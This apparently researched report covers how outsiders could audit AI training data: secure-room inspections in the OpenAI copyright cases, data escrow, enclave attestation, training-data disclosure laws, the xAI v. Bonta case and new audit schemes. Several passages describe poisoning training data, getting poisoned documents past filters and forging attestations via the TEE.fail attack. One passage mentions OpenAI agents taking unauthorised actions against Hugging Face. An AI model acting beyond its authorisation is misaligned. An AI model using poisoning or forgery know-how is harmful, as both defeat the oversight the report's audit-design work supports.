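| Notice | The publishers give five days' notice of a visit and name each new reviewer five business days ahead |
| Hours | 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days; with notice, Microsoft tries to let searches run overnight |
| Machine | Microsoft provides a secured laptop with tools for viewing and searching the data |
| Extra software | The publishers supply licensed copies seven days ahead, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse them |
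| Devices | Reviewers may not bring in phones, cameras or drives, except to copy their notes under supervision at the end of the day |
| Notes | Reviewers may record counts, match scores and which files they found, but may not copy the data or encrypt their notes |
| Monitoring | Microsoft may watch from outside the room, and only to prevent copying |
| Excerpts | Microsoft has seven business days to supply limited excerpts for court papers or to object |

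If Microsoft objected to releasing an excerpt, the two sides had three business days to discuss it, and the publishers could then ask the judge to decide. Only people cleared to see "attorneys' eyes only" material could read the data or the notes. An auditor would need different disclosure terms, because a safety audit has little value if the auditor can't publish its conclusions.

The inspection of OpenAI's data began in the autumn of 2024. OpenAI provided two virtual machines (separate computing environments running on shared hardware). The publishers' lawyers and experts spent over 150 hours searching in the first three weeks of November, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). A person spending one minute on each document could read only about 9,000 in that time, so the inspectors had to rely on software.

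The software caused much of the trouble. In a July 2026 court filing, the Times and the other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They write that OpenAI refused to install some programs they had supplied and shut down searches that were still running. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines.

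OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account of the erasure. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again. Whoever was at fault, the inspectors depended on the company they were investigating to look after their work. An auditor should have storage the developer can't alter and keep a record of every search so that someone can repeat it.

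The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf. They now believe they never needed to visit the room. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI had told the court that it had no tools for searching the training data efficiently. The News Plaintiffs allege that it had already built such tools for an internal project called Giraffe and had used them to look for the publishers' articles. According to their filing, OpenAI handed over the results about nine months after the hearing.

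The publishers have asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for this and for deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", and defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The public copy of the publishers' filing blacks out most of the key testimony, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An auditor could avoid a similar dispute by asking the developer before the inspection for a signed list of its search tools and any relevant searches it has already run.

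The News Plaintiffs count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences in disputes over searches of the training data and the conversation logs. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs but put off a decision on an earlier request for penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

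The publishers say 10.8 million articles were taken, PPC Land reports. As of 2 November 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on the main copyright questions, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

In the authors' case, the court went further than secure-room inspection and in January 2025 ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete copy of "English Colang", a dataset used to train GPT-4. The law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains that OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, arguing that producing everything would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The judge kept the dataset's size and technical details secret and told the two sides to agree on a security plan.

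Known works are much easier to look for than unknown poisoned documents, as OpenAI's proposed 20,000-word minimum shows. It would keep most novels and discard most web pages. It would also discard all poisoned documents as short as those Souly and colleagues used, which averaged 1,680 tokens.

The publishers and authors also had the text of the works they were looking for, so they could search for matching phrases. Each match was evidence in itself, and missing a tenth of the articles would hardly have weakened their case. An auditor looking for poisoned documents has no known text to search for, and could miss the whole attack by missing one group of documents.

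A secure room is best suited to reading samples. One person could read 4,000 documents in about eight days under Microsoft's opening hours. A room with a laptop is much less useful for scanning a corpus. If a classifier took a thousandth of a second per document, a laptop with ten processor cores would need nearly four months to check the example corpus. For a full scan, the auditor would need access to a computing cluster from inside the room and enough time to get its own classifier approved and installed.

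The publishers could also ask a judge to overrule OpenAI. A private auditor cannot do this unless a law allows it, so the audit contract should name someone to settle disputes quickly and let the auditor publish any refusal.

### Data escrow: keeping a copy for later

Questions about a model can arise years after an auditor's visit, and data escrow would keep the evidence available to answer them. The idea comes from software, where a supplier may leave its source code with a custodian who releases it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. For training corpora, escrow is still a proposal. The court order for English Colang is the closest parallel because it gave a complete dataset to people outside the company.

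#### What the developer could deposit

The simplest form of escrow is to deposit the full corpus. The example corpus is about 400 terabytes of text, which would fit on twenty 20-terabyte hard disks. At an assumed $50 per terabyte, disks for three copies would cost $60,000. Sending one copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than four days. Even if the developer also deposited ten times as much discarded text, the disks would fit in a few cabinets. Storage is therefore not the main obstacle for text, though pictures and video would need far more space.

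The developer could instead deposit only the 3.2 terabytes of hashes. The custodian could later confirm that a particular document was in the corpus, but if the developer lost or deleted the corpus, the custodian could not recover the documents from the hashes.

A third version encrypts the full corpus and divides the key among several parties. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and writes:

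f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

It gives each of five parties one point on the curve: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51 and f(5) = 72. Any three of them can work out the key. The holders of the first three points, for example, would calculate:

key = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two parties together learn nothing about the key. The five parties might be the developer, the auditor, a regulator, a court officer and a university. Any three of the others could open the deposit over the developer's objection, but neither the regulator nor the auditor could open it alone.

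An encrypted deposit looks like random noise, so the custodian can't tell whether it holds the corpus or junk data. To make the deposit checkable, the developer could encrypt the corpus in many small batches with separate keys. The auditor would decrypt 300 batches chosen at random and compare their documents with the developer's earlier commitment. If all 300 matched, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the batches would fail this check, though those might be the batches the developer least wanted anyone to read.

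Separate keys also limit how much data is exposed when the deposit is opened. To investigate one supplier's documents, the parties can unlock only those batches.

#### Who could hold it, and for how long

A government institute would have experience handling secrets, but a developer might fear that the government would use the data for other purposes. A commercial escrow company would be more neutral, though few can defend themselves against a hostile intelligence service. A cloud provider has the equipment, but the large ones also invest in AI developers or build their own models. It may be best to leave the encrypted copy with a commercial custodian and give the key shares to organisations in different countries.

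The custodian should keep the deposit for at least as long as anyone uses the model, since someone may discover a backdoor long after release. If the developer uses the model to generate training data for a successor, investigators may need the older corpus for as long as the successor is in use.

Such long storage conflicts with privacy law, which may give people a right to have their data deleted. If every document is encrypted with its own key, the custodian can destroy the key to one document and keep only its hash, although this means managing more keys.

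Theft would be serious because the deposit collects years of a developer's work in one place. A rival could train on the stolen corpus and skip much of the crawling and filtering. The damage would be worse if the deposit included documents that a safety filter had removed. Encryption and split keys greatly reduce this risk until somebody opens the deposit.

Even if nobody steals the data, a custodian that stored a full image corpus might end up holding child abuse images. Knowingly possessing them is a crime in the United States, so the custodian could be in legal trouble once a search revealed them. The developer could remove every known image before the deposit, but some unknown ones would probably remain. Large-scale escrow would therefore need a legal exemption for custodians, with a duty to report any such images they find.

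A deposit could also expose the developer to lawsuits. Copying books for a custodian might itself raise copyright questions, and a court could order the custodian to hand over the deposit as evidence. Developers therefore have a reason to keep less data than people who sue them would want. The News Plaintiffs mention that authors in the same litigation planned a separate motion over OpenAI's alleged destruction of book-related data. An earlier deposit might have shown what that data contained, which helps explain why a developer would be reluctant to make one.

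### Using secure hardware to check a remote search

Some processors can help with the problem that OpenMined left unsolved. They can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypt its memory. In principle, even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside.

When a program starts in a secure enclave, the processor calculates a hash of the code and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, producing an attestation. An outsider can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip loaded that exact program.

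For a corpus audit, the steps would be:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the corpus.
2. The auditor and the developer agree on the search program and publish its hash.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so the developer can't reuse an old result.
4. The enclave loads the program, which reads every document and recalculates the commitment as it goes.
5. If the recalculated value matches the published one, the program releases its result, signed together with the code's hash, the commitment and the random number.

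If a developer removed even one document before the search, the program would calculate a different commitment and would not report a result. The extra hashing would take little compute. The same method could verify an encrypted escrow deposit if the program encrypted each batch while recalculating the commitment.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave, so that the model's owner and the auditor could keep their material secret from each other. The way to prove which program ran is much the same for searching a corpus as for testing a model. A corpus search could be simpler in some respects, because a keyword search or a small classifier doesn't need a large model in protected memory.

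The protection has known weaknesses. An observer may learn something about the data from how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. Flaws in the chip can let an attacker read protected memory until the manufacturer fixes them. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer. Even with a valid attestation, the approved program may contain mistakes.

Physical access is a particular concern in audits because the developer may own the server and have a reason to tamper with it. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it, which may be acceptable when a customer rents a server from a cloud company. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys,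 which an attacker can use to forge a statement that an approved program ran.

The auditor should therefore insist on a machine in a neutral data centre, or at least one that both sides have inspected and sealed. With that precaution, secure hardware would make a false search result much harder to produce. It would not prove that the committed corpus was the one that trained the model, because the enclave can process only the data that the developer supplies.

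### Choosing between them

| Method | What the auditor can ask | What the developer risks | Main reason to doubt the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote query | Any calculation the developer approves, usually without reading the documents | A leak through code or results that it failed to check properly | The developer may run other code or use other data |
| Secure room | To read and search whatever is on the machine | Inspectors may remember or note down secrets | The developer controls the machine and chooses what to put on it |
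| Escrow of the full corpus | Almost anything, including questions that arise years later | Theft, court orders and liability for illegal content | The deposit may differ from the data that trained the model |
| Escrow of hashes only | Whether a particular document was in the corpus | Very little | The developer may no longer have the documents |

Remote queries are the easiest option for a developer to accept, and they suit questions that software can answer over the whole corpus, such as how many documents a weapons classifier flags. An auditor could place a fair amount of trust in the answer given an earlier commitment and secure hardware controlled by a neutral party. Without these safeguards, the auditor relies on the developer's word.

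A secure room is better than remote queries when people need to read the data and follow up on what they notice. It suits post-training sets, grading instructions and documents a remote search has flagged. An auditor who spots a strange code in three demonstrations can search for more examples that afternoon, instead of writing a new program and waiting for approval.

Full escrow would help most with problems that nobody knew to look for at release, but it would also burden the developer most. A company could start by depositing its post-training data, which is small, and hashes of everything else. It would then have to promise to keep the pretraining documents itself, and a regulator or customer would need a way to penalize it for breaking that promise.

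## Disclosure laws and the trade-secret challenge in xAI v. Bonta

Developers have little reason to agree to an inspection or an escrow deposit unless a law or a court makes them. California and the European Union now require them to publish summaries of their training data, which is much less than an auditor would need. Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block California's law, arguing that it forces the company to disclose trade secrets.

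### What California's AB 2013 requires

Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians, free or paid, and reaches back to systems released since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the twelve topics the summary must cover:

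1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points they contain, with ranges or estimates for datasets that keep changing
4. what types of data they contain
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
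8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the data
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the statute counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training, so a summary has to cover post-training data too. But the law doesn't define "high-level". In its complaint, xAI asks whether a developer could give "the Internet" as a source or would have to name specific sources such as the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's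 Unfair Competition Law.

The summaries published so far give little detail. OpenAI groups the data for its systems into public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI posted a summary the day after it sued, with similarly broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, particularly OpenAI's.

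An auditor could learn from OpenAI's broad categories that the company trained on partners' data, but not whether that data made up 1% or 40% of a particular model's corpus. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of their drawings. A summary might name a dataset and a collection period for the illustrator to look into, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

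### The EU's template

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Developers fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary at release, and older models need one by 2 August 2027, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025).

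The form covers pretraining and post-training. What a developer must publish depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets of its type, such as text | Names of smaller datasets, which it can describe in general terms |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what types of data | Licensors' names, amounts and prices |
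| Other private datasets | Names of any that are already publicly known | Names of the others |
| Its own web crawling | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and how much came from each site |
| Users | Whether it used data from its models or its other services | The conversations themselves |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated it | The instructions given to those models |

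Smaller companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* explains that the Commission considered the need to protect trade secrets.

The form lets developers omit a lot. They can report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the top band is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as the 100-trillion-token example corpus. A developer that used 20 trillion tokens from public datasets could leave out the name of any dataset under 600 billion tokens, the equivalent of 600 million documents of 1,000 tokens each.

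The domain list is the most useful part for an outsider, who can use it to check whether a developer crawled a particular forum or newspaper. It is less useful for measuring skew because it doesn't show how much text came from each domain and because, as Waight and colleagues found, state-coordinated text often appears on ordinary sites.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask developers for much more information in confidence. Annex XI of the Act requires developers to document how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered their data, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from this requirement unless their models pose a systemic risk. The AI Office can demand this documentation, and Article 91 lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess compliance.

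If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model and to appoint independent experts to help. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Neither article expressly mentions inspecting the corpus, although "additional information" might include samples of it. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Nearly three months later, Orr still described early compliance with the Californian and European laws as broad and vague, though the article's example was OpenAI's Californian summary. Models released before August 2025 can go without an EU summary for another eight months.

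### What the summaries can establish

Under both laws, developers write their own summaries and don't have to prove that they are complete. The threat of a fine may discourage a developer from lying to the AI Office, but the confidential documentation also comes from the developer.

The summaries cover the content question only in broad terms. They can show that a corpus includes web forums or synthetic text, but not whether it contains instructions for making a nerve agent or 250 poisoned documents. They don't cover the effect question, which the AI Office could investigate by testing a model under Article 92.

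A summary gives an auditor public claims to check. If a developer says it stopped collecting data in March and the auditor finds web pages from May, either the summary is wrong or somebody added data later. When checking for subliminal learning, the auditor could also compare the synthetic data generators named in the summary with the developer's internal records.

### xAI's claims and the March 2026 ruling

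xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The company has since become SpaceXAI, but the case keeps its original name.

xAI's first claim relies on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. A trade secret must be kept secret and be valuable because competitors don't know it, so publishing it destroys it.

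Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that xAI makes this claim in two ways. The more aggressive version is that California is simply appropriating its property. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case on that basis. The more conventional version is that the law damages the property so badly that the state should have to pay. To decide the second version, a court weighs the economic damage, the law's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected, when it invested, to keep the information secret.

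xAI's best point is probably about expectations. It began acquiring data for Grok in spring 2023, but California's legislature did not take up AB 2013 until January 2024, and the law applies to models already released by then. Hattingh replies that states have long made companies disclose information about products such as cleaning chemicals and cookware. AI regulation was also so new in 2023 that a developer could hardly assume none would follow.

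xAI's other main claim is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The outcome may depend on how strictly the courts review the law. Under "strict scrutiny", which xAI wants, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, such as product information. xAI also argues that the law is too vague to follow.

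On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A company has to describe a secret in some detail to show that it has one, though courts can let it file those details under seal.

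On free speech, Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. According to PPC Land, he thought it "strained credulity" to argue that no consumer could use the information. He also wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI had to show that it was likely to win to block the law at that stage. The vagueness claim also failed for the time being, partly because xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

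xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so xAI's claims could continue even if it loses.

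A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could also endanger laws that require developers to publish safety information, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Confidential reporting might be easier to defend. Bernal distinguished between requiring a company to report to the government and requiring it to inform the public directly, which generally triggers strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.

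### The trade-secret argument at its strongest

Leading developers can buy similar chips and read the same research, so their choice of data is one of the main ways they can get ahead. xAI argues in its complaint that a developer succeeds partly by finding sources its competitors don't have, and that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset, it would almost certainly acquire it too. In its reply brief on appeal, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

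Mixing ratios and filters may be even more valuable. Suppose a developer trains 200 small models to find out how much code and mathematics to include. At the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues estimated for theirs, the experiments would cost $7 million. The resulting ratios would fit on one page, and a competitor that read them could skip most of the experiments. Patents would not help much, because nobody outside a rival company could easily tell whether it had copied the ratios.

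Disclosing training sources can also expose a developer to lawsuits. A list of the sites it crawled gives publishers much more evidence against it than the phrase "publicly available data" does, so an honest developer could face higher legal costs than a vague one. Orr acknowledges that copyright litigation has encouraged developers to be secretive.

Detailed disclosure could also help attackers poison training data. They could use a published list of crawled domains to find expired domains worth buying for the kind of attack Carlini and colleagues described. If the developer also published its filter, attackers could write documents to get past it.

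### Replies to the argument

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose very little of this information. Hattingh points out that a developer with a new filtering method can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. The law doesn't require mixing ratios either. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty. Their compliance is good evidence that publishing a vague summary does little harm, but it doesn't show that publishing a detailed one would be harmless.

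Supporters of the law compare it to an ingredient label. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, stresses that the law doesn't require developers to publish datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. It adds that at a hearing, xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients. American food labels reveal a little more than AB 2013 requires, because they list ingredients in order of weight.

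The risk of lawsuits is a weaker reason for legal protection. Trade-secret law exists to protect information from competitors, and a developer that used books unlawfully shouldn't be able to use it to conceal that. A developer that acted lawfully could still face expensive claims, but if its rivals had to publish the same information, it would at least not be singled out for its honesty.

Hattingh argues that information about sources can help outsiders assess the risk of a poisoning attack. For instance, they might notice that a developer relies heavily on a site anyone can edit. Attackers can already guess that developers crawl large public sites, so a list of those sites would not help them much. But secrecy seems justified for a filter's rules.

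An auditor can inspect data without publishing it, which is the most important reply to the trade-secret objection. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest. xAI argues that training data is valuable, citing court orders that restricted it to "attorneys' eyes only" in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity. But those orders also show that outsiders can examine valuable data without making it public.

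xAI already limits employees to the datasets they need and alerts its security staff when someone opens or moves certain data. Auditors could work under the same controls, with a ban on joining a competitor for a year or two afterwards. Some risk of leaks would remain, but it would be far smaller than the risk from putting the details on a website. The trade-secret argument therefore justifies limits on what an auditor publishes much better than it justifies refusing an audit.

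### Seeing the decisions behind the data

Orr argues that even detailed lists of contents would not make developers accountable, because they show what is in a dataset but not why. Developers build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, then describe the process as if it had been orderly. Readers never learn what alternatives were considered, so they can't easily challenge the choices made. Orr compares the current summaries to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater".

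Suppose a developer tests two thresholds for a filter that scores the quality of forum posts. The stricter one makes the model slightly better at mathematics but removes most posts written in Nigerian English, and the developer chooses it. The developer could then truthfully state in its AB 2013 summary that it filtered the data to improve quality. An auditor with only the finished corpus might notice that posts in Nigerian English were scarce, but could not tell whether the developer knew about the problem or how much worse the model would have been at mathematics if the posts had been kept.

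To find out, the auditor would need records made at the time, including the results of both tests, each version of the filter, and the message or meeting note in which somebody chose between them. For other decisions, the auditor would need the crawler's rules for choosing pages, the instructions to data labellers, the results of experiments with different mixtures, and the reasons for rejecting a supplier. The auditor should also interview the people who made the choices, since engineers settle many things in conversation. The developer should commit to these records as it creates them, just as it does with the data.

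Recording every small decision would be a burden, and engineers may write less candidly if they expect an auditor to read their notes. A reasonable compromise would be to require a short written explanation for any change that adds, removes or reweights more than 1% of the corpus (a billion documents in the example corpus). Post-training data would need a much lower threshold, because a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour.

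Orr's criticism applies most strongly to skew, because the auditor has to judge whether the developer's choices were reasonable. It matters less for illegal images, which the developer has to remove no matter why it collected them. With poisoned documents, the decision records could help the auditor tell whether an outsider got past the filters or an employee changed the filters to let the documents through.

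## Independent audit schemes and whether they reach training data

Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to have an outsider check their training-data summaries. Several newer schemes do send independent auditors into AI companies, but most are designed to examine how a company manages risk and how its models behave. An auditor could therefore complete some of these audits without looking at the training corpus.

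### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a detailed plan for such audits. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and relies less on unverified claims. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Access to training data | What the auditor still assumes |
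|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Only the company's attestations about its training processes | That most of what the company says is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Subsets of the data | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | The training data, plus training logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
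| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | The training data, plus tamper-evident logs across the company's systems | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At this level, the auditor relies entirely on the developer's statements about the corpus. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began quickly.

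The value of an AAL-2 audit would depend on who chose the subsets. A random 1% of the example corpus would contain a billion documents and have a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents, though the auditor would still have to recognise it as poisoned. If the developer chose the 1%, it could easily leave out all 250.

Even full access doesn't guarantee that anyone will search the data. Brundage and colleagues list the auditor's main methods for each level, such as testing models, interviewing staff and reviewing decisions, but none involves searching the corpus. The closest is automated detection of undisclosed training at AAL-3, which would help with the completeness question but not the content question. They mention data poisoning as an example of a risk that both a conventional security audit and an AI audit could miss, and they make the lead auditor responsible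 for closing such gaps.

The plan includes two other ideas that would help a corpus audit. The first is to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer may have internal models and versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and an audit of its flagship model's corpus would miss the data used for those. The second is to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a developer won't show its post-training data and gives no good reason, for instance, the auditor should count that against the developer in the report rather than omit the subject.

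### Illinois SB 315

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315 and became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) requires audits, starting in 2028, of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model trained on the example corpus would pass that threshold at about 167 billion parameters.

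Each year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when it releases a model. The framework must cover ten topics, none of which is training data. They include how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, responds to incidents and protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering.

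The audit would therefore cover the corpus mainly where the developer has made promises about it. If the developer's framework says that it filters weapons-related text out of its pretraining data, the auditor has to check whether it did, but there may be nothing to check if the framework doesn't mention data. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks.

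The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what a corpus auditor would look for. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, certain acts by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. A political slant would not normally qualify. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, as much of the hazardous text in a web crawl is.

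When an audit does cover data, the auditor has fairly strong rights. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the developer's premises, as in the inspections for the copyright cases against OpenAI. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. The developer makes the redactions but generally has to describe and justify them.

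The maximum fine for a first violation, including failing to have an audit, is $1 million. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost roughly the same, so the fine alone would be a weak deterrent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and calls for internal monitoring, safety controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

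| Due by | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance |

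The companies have no deadline for completing the audits. They are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to measure the company against. None of the five commitments mentions training data, though a company could choose to count its data filters as safety controls and have them audited.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from the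 accreditation she recommends. Her criticism still seems fair, since a company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow task and truthfully say it had hired an external auditor.

### A proposal for mandatory dataset reporting

Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring developers above a certain threshold to disclose their datasets to a third-party evaluator. The corpus would be the subject of the evaluation, rather than something an auditor might request while checking a safety framework.

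The proposal also includes reporting by data vendors, which would help the evaluator check whether the developer's disclosure is complete. If a vendor reported selling a developer two million conversations and the developer disclosed only one million, the evaluator would know to ask about the rest. Vendor reports wouldn't cover synthetic data that the developer generated itself. For that, the evaluator would need commitments made during training.

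A threshold based on computing power would also miss some important datasets. A small company could fine-tune an open model on a few thousand harmful examples with very little computing power. A threshold low enough to cover such cases would also cover thousands of harmless projects, so the reporting duty makes most sense for the few developers that train the largest models.

### Control over what auditors publish

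An auditor who finds a problem in the data may not be free to publish it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals.

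*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses to Reuters. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to review and approve reports by new firms until those firms are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve reports in full. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that the cuts were large. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

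In August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published an investigation that shows how such an arrangement can work. They examined unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI could remove non-public information and that the researchers changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. The researchers also said that, apart from the exclusions they had identified, they left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Readers can't check that claim, but they do know that OpenAI had input into the report.

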